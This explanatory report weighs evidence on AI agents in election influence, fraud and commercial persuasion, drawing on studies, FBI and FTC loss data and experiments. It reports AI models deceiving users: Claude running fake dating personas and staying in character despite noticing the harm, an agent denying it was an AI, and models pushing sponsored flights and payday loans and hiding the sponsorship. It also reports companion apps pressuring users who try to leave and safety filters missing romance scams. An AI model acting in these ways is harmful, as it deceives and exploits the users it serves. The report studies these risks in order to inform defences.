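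Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer back, and recent experiments have found that conversations with AI can change people's opinions. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts these findings but doubts that they carry over to elections. The researchers paid participants to talk to the models, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. Voters may also come to discount chatbots, as many already discount politicians and newspapers they distrust. His objection is about how many people would listen, and those who did might still change their minds.

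### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

The most detailed test of these claims on a real operation examined the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 US Twitter users who had agreed to share their account details. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and late October 2016, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts, 1.2 billion in all, from every account these people followed, and identified those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

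Exposure to the Russian posts was heavily concentrated, with 1% of respondents accounting for 70% of it and 10% accounting for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of about four Russian posts a day in their timelines, and the median was zero. They had an average of 106 posts a day from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mostly to people already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

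Eady and colleagues then looked at how each person's answers had changed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight issues, such as the border wall, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. They also compared respondents' predicted votes with those the model predicted if nobody had seen a Russian post. Exposure changed the vote for Trump by an estimated −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. This is a slight decrease, the opposite of what Russia wanted, and is indistinguishable from zero. A broader measure, which also counted Clinton supporters who stayed at home or chose a third party, gave an estimate of −0.4 points.

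Because failing to detect an effect does not show that there was none, the researchers tested how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they could exclude anything above 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, that result would still allow a shift of up to six points. Exposure was not random, and the researchers could see which posts were in a person's timeline but not which ones the person read. They did not study Facebook or the hacking of political opponents.

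Those who expect more from agents reply that Russia's 2016 campaign was limited by its human workforce. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* gives this some support, putting the team at about 400 people who published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at their busiest. Software could replace much of that work. But the exposure data suggest that the campaign lacked popular accounts more than content. Only 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts that appeared in respondents' timelines, and by election day 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users. Agents might help by trying out many more accounts until a few became popular, or they might just add to the 99% that hardly anyone noticed. The 2016 data don't show which is more likely, and they contain no evidence that a larger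 staff would have changed votes.

### What operators have gained from AI

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for Graphika, a company that investigates online influence, reviewed nine more recent operations in which AI did some of the work. It concluded that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality stayed low and few real users responded. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, and its operators sometimes left instructions to the AI in the published articles. A network very probably based in China rewrote stories from the state broadcaster CGTN to hide their origin, then illustrated some of them with pictures that still carried the CGTN logo.

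The sample probably makes operations look clumsier than they are on average, because investigators find the careless ones most easily. Engagement can also be a poor guide to reach. Shadow Play, a set of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy count it as a failure because it drew few genuine comments. The views may be inflated, but people can watch a video without commenting. The quality of operations may also have improved since. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* (2026) compares pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 and describes them as behaving more like people. The company offers its own method for finding such accounts, so it benefits commercially if they are hard to spot.

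Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared one operation before and after it adopted AI. Their paper is also called *Generative propaganda* but is unrelated to the study of influencers and consultants. It examines DC Weekly, a Russia-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites with minor edits. From then on, they used a language model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. Leaked notes show that they also used a model to score possible source stories for importance. The researchers collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023.

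| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Main sources** | The Gateway Pundit and RT | Fox News and Russian state media |
| **Articles per day** | Baseline (the busier months) | 2.4 times the baseline |
| **Mix of topics within an article** | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| **Score for mentioning guns (0 to 1)** | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| **Score for mentioning crime (0 to 1)** | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| **Score for international news (0 to 1)** | 0.70 | 0.83 |
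| **Score for US domestic news (0 to 1)** | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The 2.4-fold increase is a cautious figure, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change and Wack and colleagues left that period out of the baseline. They measured the mix of topics by entropy, which is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as it spreads over more. They interpret the increase as greater variety on the site, but the average is taken article by article, so it shows only that individual articles mixed more topics. The other scores come from a language model that judged articles from June and October. War broke out between Israel and Hamas in October, but the rise in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

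To compare quality, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after it. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

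These results conflict with Graphika's less than they seem to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judged AI content against what a skilled propagandist might produce, while Wack and colleagues compared it with the copied articles it replaced. AI text can be poor by the first standard and still be no worse than the copied articles. The extra output is also evidence against part of the sceptics' argument about cost. Copying an article is nearly free, yet the operators published far more once they had AI, which suggests that labour had limited their output, although Wack and colleagues cannot exclude other changes within the operation. They did not measure whether the site gained readers. They also showed the articles directly to survey participants, so the experiment did not test whether people would choose to read them.

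In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns as well as increase their quantity, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. Her position is between the two camps, and she claims less than the sceptics, who expect the effect to stay small.

### Changing the conversation

Some operators may not need to change anyone's mind. DC Weekly's routine articles probably served mainly to make the site look real and so lend credibility to a few invented stories. One was that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

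Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, two of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, have since measured how far such stories spread. They describe the work in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Their team followed 11 fabricated stories about Zelenskyy's extravagance from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that uses influencers to spread its inventions in ordinary conversation. Each story contained a distinctive word, such as "Cartier", that hardly anyone had used in connection with him before. The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that contained this word before and after the story appeared. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of all X posts mentioning him in the week after its release.

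This is the best-supported reply to the argument from scarce attention. Linvill and Warren argue that changing what people talk about can matter as much as changing what they think, partly because politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion. A prominent person can also supply the audience that an operator lacks. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance repeated one of the network's fabrications. Still, the 8% includes people who mocked or denied the stories, and the team chose stories that were already well documented, which may have spread further than most. The influencers who spread the stories were human, so the result does not show that agents could do the same.

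Other operators may want to spread distrust. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's largest success in 2016 may have been to convince Americans that its campaign had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election. This is plausible, but their study did not measure it. Simon, one of the sceptics, thinks a gradual loss of trust in institutions is a greater danger than persuasive AI, and expects careless use of AI by governments, parties and the media to contribute to it. He and his co-authors also warn that exaggerated alarm about AI can reduce trust in accurate news.

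### Small shifts and close votes

A small effect can still decide a close election. Eady and colleagues compare their estimate with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, which was 0.77 percentage points. The comparison needs two adjustments. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the upper end of the study's interval, 0.78 points, would move the margin by 1.56 points. But all the respondents used Twitter, and only about 21% of American adults did. If Russia's campaign affected nobody else and Twitter users voted at the same rate as other people, the margin would move by 1.56 × 0.21, or about 0.33 points. That is less than half of Trump's margin, even using the upper end of the interval. A campaign two and a half times as effective as that upper limit would have been enough to decide the state.

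Direct evidence also shows that small effects are real. Simon and Altay cite an eight-month advertising experiment on two million persuadable US voters, which was large enough to detect small differences in turnout. So the reply's arithmetic is sound, and campaigns can have effects of the relevant kind, but the reply lacks a case in which AI agents produced such an effect.

Jones and Bergen also raise the possibility that opposing campaigns may cancel each other out. Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument about demand applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties can reach voters about equally well, because partisans there already have all the misinformation they want. Many of the races that a small shift could decide are of this kind. The protection is weaker where only one side has agents, as when a foreign government intervenes or a ruling party faces an opposition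 with little money. Simon, Altay and Mercier draw mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and accept that AI could do more harm elsewhere, where researchers have less data.

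## The case that fraud is where agents do most harm

Many doubts about political agents concern scale. A campaign has to influence many voters, and the votes it changes affect the result only if the race is close. A fraudster needs only a few victims, because each one pays separately. The argument that fraud is the most harmful use of influence agents starts from this difference.

Some of the sceptics' other objections also apply less to fraud. A romance scam does not have to overcome lifelong party loyalty, as a political campaign might, and an operator who writes to a thousand strangers can ignore the 990 who are not interested. Fraudsters also get better feedback than campaigners do, because a payment shows them exactly which approach worked.

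### The break-even success rate

Suppose an operator spends c on each person contacted and gains g from each victim. If a share p of the people contacted become victims, the operator earns an average of pg − c per person. This is zero when:

p = c/g

This value of p is the break-even success rate. For example, if each victim yields $2,000, an agent that costs $0.50 per target breaks even when one target in 4,000 pays. If human labour costs $50 per target, one in 40 has to pay.

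A scam that works on one person in 500 falls between these two rates. With 10,000 targets, it would take a total of $40,000 from 20 victims. Nobody would attempt it with human staff, who would cost $500,000, but agents would cost only $5,000.

Cheaper conversation therefore changes who is worth contacting. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The insiders described dropping targets who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts, because each relationship took weeks of work. An operator with cheap agents would have less reason to drop these targets.

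The size of the gain matters as much as the cost. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the average loss per investment fraud complaint was about $118,500. If an operator kept $100,000 of that and spent $50 on human labour per target, the fraud would break even with one victim in every 2,000 targets. Large investment frauds can therefore be profitable without agents, which suggests that agents would make the most difference to frauds that take smaller sums.

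### A network of dating apps

A network of more than 20 dating apps, which Anthropic traced to a China-based studio, shows how many people an operator can reach when AI makes conversation cheap. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but it used Claude to run the personas and to help build the apps. In two weeks, the personas handled about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, mainly in the United States.

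That is almost 170,000 messages a day. If the personas wrote half of them, and a human worker could send one message a minute for eight hours, the studio would have needed about 175 people working each day to replace Claude. The workers would also have had to remember what each of the 4,700 personas had told each user.

The studio paid its gig workers for each message, video call and social media follow. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. A third model produced profile pictures. A user might therefore be talking to software, or to a person choosing between replies that software had written.

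Users had to buy in-app coins to keep messaging, so they might spend more the longer a persona kept them interested. Anthropic does not report how much money the studio took in total, so the case is good evidence of the scale on which agents can deceive people but provides little evidence of how much users lost.

No single exchange revealed the fraud to Claude. Its instructions and its warm replies to lonely users looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, which many companies sell openly to people who know they are talking to software. The studio had promised users real people, and the app was charging them for messages, but neither fact appeared in the conversations.

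This does not fully excuse the model. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Better judgement within the conversation might have helped these users, but it would not have exposed the business as a whole. Anthropic did that by linking accounts, then banned them and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

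Automatic filters have the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering the trust-building part of a romance scam, then ran every message through three widely used safety filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which are full of threats and urgent demands, but only 2% of the romance scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance scams, but always for the wrong reason, such as classing a friendly joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

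The researchers recommend examining whole conversations for typical patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. This could work against investment scams, but it would probably have missed the dating apps, where the request for money came from the app rather than the persona. App stores and payment companies were better placed to connect the two.

### Trials of AI in romance scams and phishing

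Romance-baiting scams, the subject of the insider interviews, have three stages. Workers contact large numbers of strangers, build a friendship or romance with those who respond, then steer them towards a fake investment platform. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of scripted text conversations. Senior staff took over for the third.

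All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily in this work, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. But none described an agent running the whole trust-building stage alone. The dating studio automated something close to that in 2026, although its aim was to sell coins.

Gressel and colleagues tested how well an agent could build trust. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept summaries of earlier chats, followed a plan for each day and restarted stalled conversations. The volunteers did not know that one partner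 was an AI.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% installed it for the agent and 18% for the human. They also reported trusting the agent more (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. Some had briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials.

The compliance result is weaker than the percentages suggest, because they represent ten people and four people. Every volunteer had both partners, so the right comparison is between those who obeyed only the agent and those who obeyed only the human. The difference of six people would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if nobody had obeyed only the human. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have chosen the app they preferred.

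The human partners were also a lenient comparison, because they took part as one of their regular work duties and lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The trial shows that an agent can keep up a false identity for a week and win considerable trust, but not that agents outperform professional criminals. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The 46% cannot be used in the break-even formula, because these volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners, while most strangers never answer a scammer's message.

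Phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or revealing a password, allows a more direct comparison between AI and skilled people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 101 participants. Generic phishing emails persuaded 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails tailored to the recipient by human experts persuaded 54%, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help. When a person could correct the AI's work, the figure was 56%.

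The groups were small and a click is only the first step towards a loss, but the trial supports the break-even argument better than the romance study does. The argument holds if an agent is about as persuasive as an expert and costs much less.

### What victims report losing

According to the FBI, people reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. About 85% of this was fraud, and the rest included data theft and similar crimes. For the first time, the annual figures also include a separate count of complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. The table shows the five kinds of fraud with the largest losses. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to redirect a company's payments.

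| | Reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment fraud** | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| **Business email compromise** | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| **Technical support fraud** | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| **Romance and confidence fraud** | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| **Government impersonation** | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
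| **All complaints** | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

These shares probably understate how often criminals use AI. A complaint counts only if it mentions AI, and the FBI says that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. A victim cannot tell, for example, that a scammer used a chatbot to translate a message. Complaints that mention AI account for only 2% of losses to romance fraud, yet every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI was using ChatGPT at work.

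But the $893 million may also include some fraud that didn't use AI, for instance if a victim only guessed that a voice was artificial or if the scammer sold a fake AI trading program. More importantly, many of these victims might have lost the same money to a human scammer, so the figure doesn't measure the losses that AI caused. The category also covers fake videos of celebrities and cloned voices, which do not require an agent. Bengio and colleagues write that many cases of AI-enabled crime have been documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe such crime is.

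Older people lose the most. Complainants aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI, more than a third of the total and 59% more than in 2024. Their average loss was $38,500, compared with $20,699 for all complainants. Complaints mentioning AI accounted for $352 million of their losses. One reason is that older people have more wealth to lose. Baby boomers, now aged between 62 and 80, hold about half of US wealth, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans Over 60* (Novak, 2026).

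According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6% of older fraud victims who reported to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had lost $100,000 or more, and their losses made up 70% of the total. In 2025, 6,769 older victims reported losses that large, nearly six times as many as in 2020.

### How much goes unreported

The FTC's own count of reported fraud came to $15.9 billion in 2025. This cannot be added to the FBI's total, because the FTC's database includes complaints collected by the FBI. The amount reported also depends heavily on the agency. For people aged 60 and over, the FBI reports $7.7 billion, while the FTC's report on older adults gives $3 billion.

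Most fraud victims don't complain to a government agency. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. After adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimated that fraud could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported amount.

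The adjustment for under-reporting is very uncertain. For older adults in 2025, the FTC's estimates run from just over $13 billion to $119.5 billion. According to Novak, the agency says this is because nobody has a good understanding of how much fraud goes unreported, "particularly when losses are high".

Estimates of total losses depend heavily on what share of large losses victims report, which researchers can hardly check. Of the $3 billion that older people reported, about $2.1 billion came from losses of $100,000 or more and $0.9 billion from smaller ones. If victims report only 5% of the smaller losses by value, the true amount of those losses is $0.9 billion/0.05, or $18 billion. The overall total is then $20.1 billion if they report every large loss. If they report only 5% of the large losses too, those alone come to $42 billion and the overall total is $60 billion.

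Under-reporting strengthens the case that fraud does enormous harm, but it barely strengthens the case that agents are responsible. Multiplying the $893 million by the same factor would assume that victims of AI-assisted fraud are as likely to complain as other victims and recognise AI equally often. There is no good evidence for either assumption.

### Harm beyond the money

Financial figures leave out most of the harm to some victims. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim complies. People under 20 made 11,316 of them and lost an average of about $115 each. The main harm is fear and shame, which often stop victims from asking for help. In the wider category of extortion, only 1,764 of the 89,129 complaints mentioned AI.

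Investment and romance scams can also endanger lives. In 2025 an FBI programme contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The programme referred 38 of them (1%) to a specialist for suicide intervention. Some victims had been about to send money they needed for medical treatment, hoping the investment would help pay for it.

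The victim of a romance scam loses a relationship as well as money. After Gressel and colleagues told their volunteers the truth, one said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That friendship had lasted a week, with no money at stake and researchers ready to step in. A real scam may last for months, and the victim may discover on the same day that both the money and the relationship are gone.

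The people who run the conversations can be victims too. Many workers in the Southeast Asian compounds were trafficked there and face violence if they miss their quotas. Automation could reduce the demand for forced labour while letting scammers reach more people. Gressel and colleagues warn that it will not free the workers immediately, and even if it did, a count of financial losses would not show it.

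### Payment controls

After a criminal or an agent persuades a victim, the money still has to reach the criminal. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze $679 million, or 58%. These controls work equally well whether a person or an agent persuaded the victim. If criminals can launder only a limited amount of money, more conversations with victims will not increase theft proportionally, much as publishing more articles does not bring a propagandist more readers.

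However, operators using cheap agents can easily absorb such losses. Suppose controls stopped 58% of payments in the illustrative scam. The average gain per victim would fall from $2,000 to $840, and the break-even rate would rise from one in 4,000 to one in 1,680 for agents, and from one in 40 to about one in 17 for human labour. Controls on this scale could put an operation with expensive staff out of business while one using agents remained profitable.

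Existing controls reach far less of the money. The $679 million is about 3% of all reported losses. The process relies on victims complaining quickly and on banks being able to hold the funds, but more than half of reported losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Controls also do nothing for someone who has been deceived but not yet asked to pay.

### Human labour

The claim that agents are much cheaper than people is weakest for the operations that do the most damage. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes it largely to Southeast Asian groups that use forced labour. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a language model. If so, the illustrative $50 for human labour is far too high for these groups, and agents have no cost advantage. The researchers expect falling model prices and police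 raids on the groups' compounds to reverse this.

Humans also keep control of the last stage. All the insiders said that senior specialists take over to extract the money, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. This limits full automation but affects costs less. If an agent cost $0.50 per target and passed one target in 100 to a specialist who cost $50, the average cost per target would be $0.50 + 0.01 × $50, or $1. The scam would break even at one victim per 2,000 targets, far below the one in 40 that an all-human operation would need.

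### Displacement of existing scams

If criminals use agents to do what their staff already did, the same victims may lose the same money. Agents then add only the harm that would not have happened without them. The FBI's long-term figures give some reason to think that this added harm has been modest so far. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and losses then rose more slowly, by about 27% a year, to $20.9 billion in 2025.

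Fraud was therefore growing faster before capable chatbots were widely available, so the rise in losses alone cannot show how much AI contributed. The effect may still be large. The pandemic and a boom in cryptocurrency may have inflated the earlier growth, and without AI the growth might have slowed more sharply.

The FTC attributes the growth in reported fraud losses since 2020 largely to people who lost $100,000 or more, which also does not quite fit the break-even argument. Human scammers could already target such victims profitably. Cheap agents should make the biggest difference to scams that take modest sums from people who were not previously worth the effort. These small frauds may have multiplied without appearing in the figures, since someone who has spent $40 on a dating app may never complain, or even find out that the other person did not exist.

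## The case that ordinary commerce is the larger danger

Small losses that nobody reports are also central to the argument that lawful commerce will do more harm than fraud. Anthropic could ban the dating studio once its investigators understood the business, but a shopping assistant that favours whichever seller pays its owner may break no rule. It can run openly on a major platform for years, and its owner has a financial reason to improve it.

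Rosenberg has made this argument since the first wave of chatbots. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) warned that people would unwittingly talk to "predatory" agents that could sell them products, feed them misinformation or extract their personal data. Rosenberg's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you* compares today's targeted advertising to buckshot and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles, which correct their course as they approach each person.

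Others put more weight on trust and on the market for data. Crawford (2024), in *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines*, expects people to let a personal agent know their schedule, friends and the places they go, because it is convenient and seems to be on their side. In the attention economy, companies sell people's attention to advertisers. Chaudhary and Penn describe a successor, the "intention economy", in which companies would compete to collect and sell signs of what people intend to do. Someone who asks an assistant about holidays in Portugal reveals a plan before booking, when a seller can still change it. According to the University of Cambridge, where both researchers work, much of this data would come from informal spoken conversation.

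### Three ways to profit from steering

The simplest method is to have an assistant favour a paying seller. A search page lists dozens of products, but an assistant usually names a handful and describes each one, so it has more influence over what the buyer considers. Its operator can add a line about preferred partners to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. The model can then put the partner's product first, describe it warmly and mention the drawbacks of the others.

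A sales agent works for the seller and may say so. It can ask about the customer's budget and worries and fit its pitch to the answers, as a good shop assistant does, but it may also have much more information about the customer. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes agents that compare prices with a user's learned preferences and willingness to pay, then buy with stored payment details. An agent loyal to the buyer could use this information to find a bargain, while a seller's agent could use it to work out that someone looking at a $220 vacuum cleaner would pay $290.

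Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, do not need a seller because the conversation is the product. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they gain when users stay longer. Unlike the dating studio, they can profit this way while telling users that the character is artificial.

### Will models favour a sponsor, and will people follow?

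*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues on different models to test whether they obey an instruction to favour sponsors. Each model played a booking assistant on a website sponsored by three airlines, serving a user who wanted to fly to Mumbai. The model could offer a sponsored flight at $1,200–1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one at $500–700. Ten models that anyone can download recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81% by model. Two older OpenAI models averaged 53%.

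When users in the experiment asked to book the cheaper airline by name, the ten models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those cases they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. In a harsher test, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user said they were in financial trouble. The ten models named a lender or this kind of loan in 95.8% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. None of the 12 models was among the leading models of late 2026, which may behave better. However, Wu and colleagues had found that most of 23 models preferred the sponsored flight.

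*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Their software secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so on average these were no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could then keep the book they chose or take $1 instead, and could change their minds after the researchers explained the experiment.

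| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search page, sponsored books at the top** | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp |
| **Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally** | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| **Chat, model told to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 pp |
| **Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
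| **Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it** | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 pp |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chat did not significantly change how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the model to persuade raised the share by 34 points. Only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. When the model was told to hide its intent, it was somewhat less persuasive, and 14.6% reported noticing bias.

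The labels were less effective than the researchers had predicted. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. Labels may help a little, but even a 12.5-point fall would leave most of the 34-point shift in place.

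The models persuaded people largely by making the alternatives sound worse. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often attached caveats to the unsponsored ones. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book, but the models chose their own tactics, so this is only a correlation. The models rarely made up facts. Some models given products labelled as sponsored presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

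It is less clear how much this harmed the participants. They kept their chosen book about as often whether or not a model had persuaded them. Roughly 35% of participants kept it, so a five-point fall after the explanation means that about one in seven of those who would have kept the book regretted the choice enough to take a dollar instead. The books cost them nothing, and people spending their own money on a laptop would probably check the advice more carefully. But a real advertiser would match products to customers instead of promoting them at random, which could make steering more effective.

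Telling people about a chatbot's purpose may work better than labelling a product. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) concludes from an experiment with 1,500 people who discussed public policy with a chatbot that disclosing its intent to persuade made it less persuasive. An "AI" label could tell them little, because 98% of those who saw no label already knew they were talking to a chatbot. But *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that flattered people about their personal disputes, and found that the warnings changed what users thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Neither experiment involved shopping.

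### When users say goodbye

When a user says goodbye, it signals that they are about to leave, which gives a companion app a convenient moment to apply pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations on three chatbots, and more often in longer conversations.

To test how companion apps respond to goodbyes, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and judged which were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently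 do without these tactics. The paper's headline rate of 37% excludes Flourish; the rate across all 1,200 goodbyes was 31%.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other characters claimed to need the user, hinted at a secret or described physically holding the user back. It is unclear how much of this the companies intended. A character written for romantic drama might beg a user to stay even if no one planned it, though the company would profit either way.

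De Freitas and his co-authors then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes before having to say goodbye. When the companion replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. The reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept them for 98 seconds and drew 3.6 messages. The other tactics held them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra activity. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

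The multiples are large because hardly anyone stayed after the polite farewell, but the most effective tactic added only 82 seconds. The participants were paid, had been told to say goodbye, and may not have needed to leave. If the tactic worked equally well every day, it would keep a daily user for about eight extra hours a year, but people might learn to ignore it.

### Advertising in the major assistants

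Advertising in AI assistants is now an established business. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) traces it from Perplexity's trials in 2024 to Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus. OpenAI began showing ads to adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans in the United States in February 2026. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October, the ad system was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users by then.

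OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers and will be separate and clearly labeled. During the test, OpenAI excluded ads from conversations about health and politics. It chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants across several messages, and an auction among advertisers. This resembles the market that Chaudhary and Penn predicted, except that OpenAI says it gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks, and no access to the chats.

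Google now shows new ads as a conversation develops. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a November test in which a user asked which foldable phone to buy. AI Mode recommended several, showed four sponsored products below the answer and asked whether the user had an iPhone or an Android phone. When the user said they loved iPhones and asked about a case, AI Mode showed four more ads. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports four sponsored placements in a single answer. Google has also extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries and promised to label them clearly (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). It plans to bring ads to its Gemini app as well (Adegbola, 2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*).

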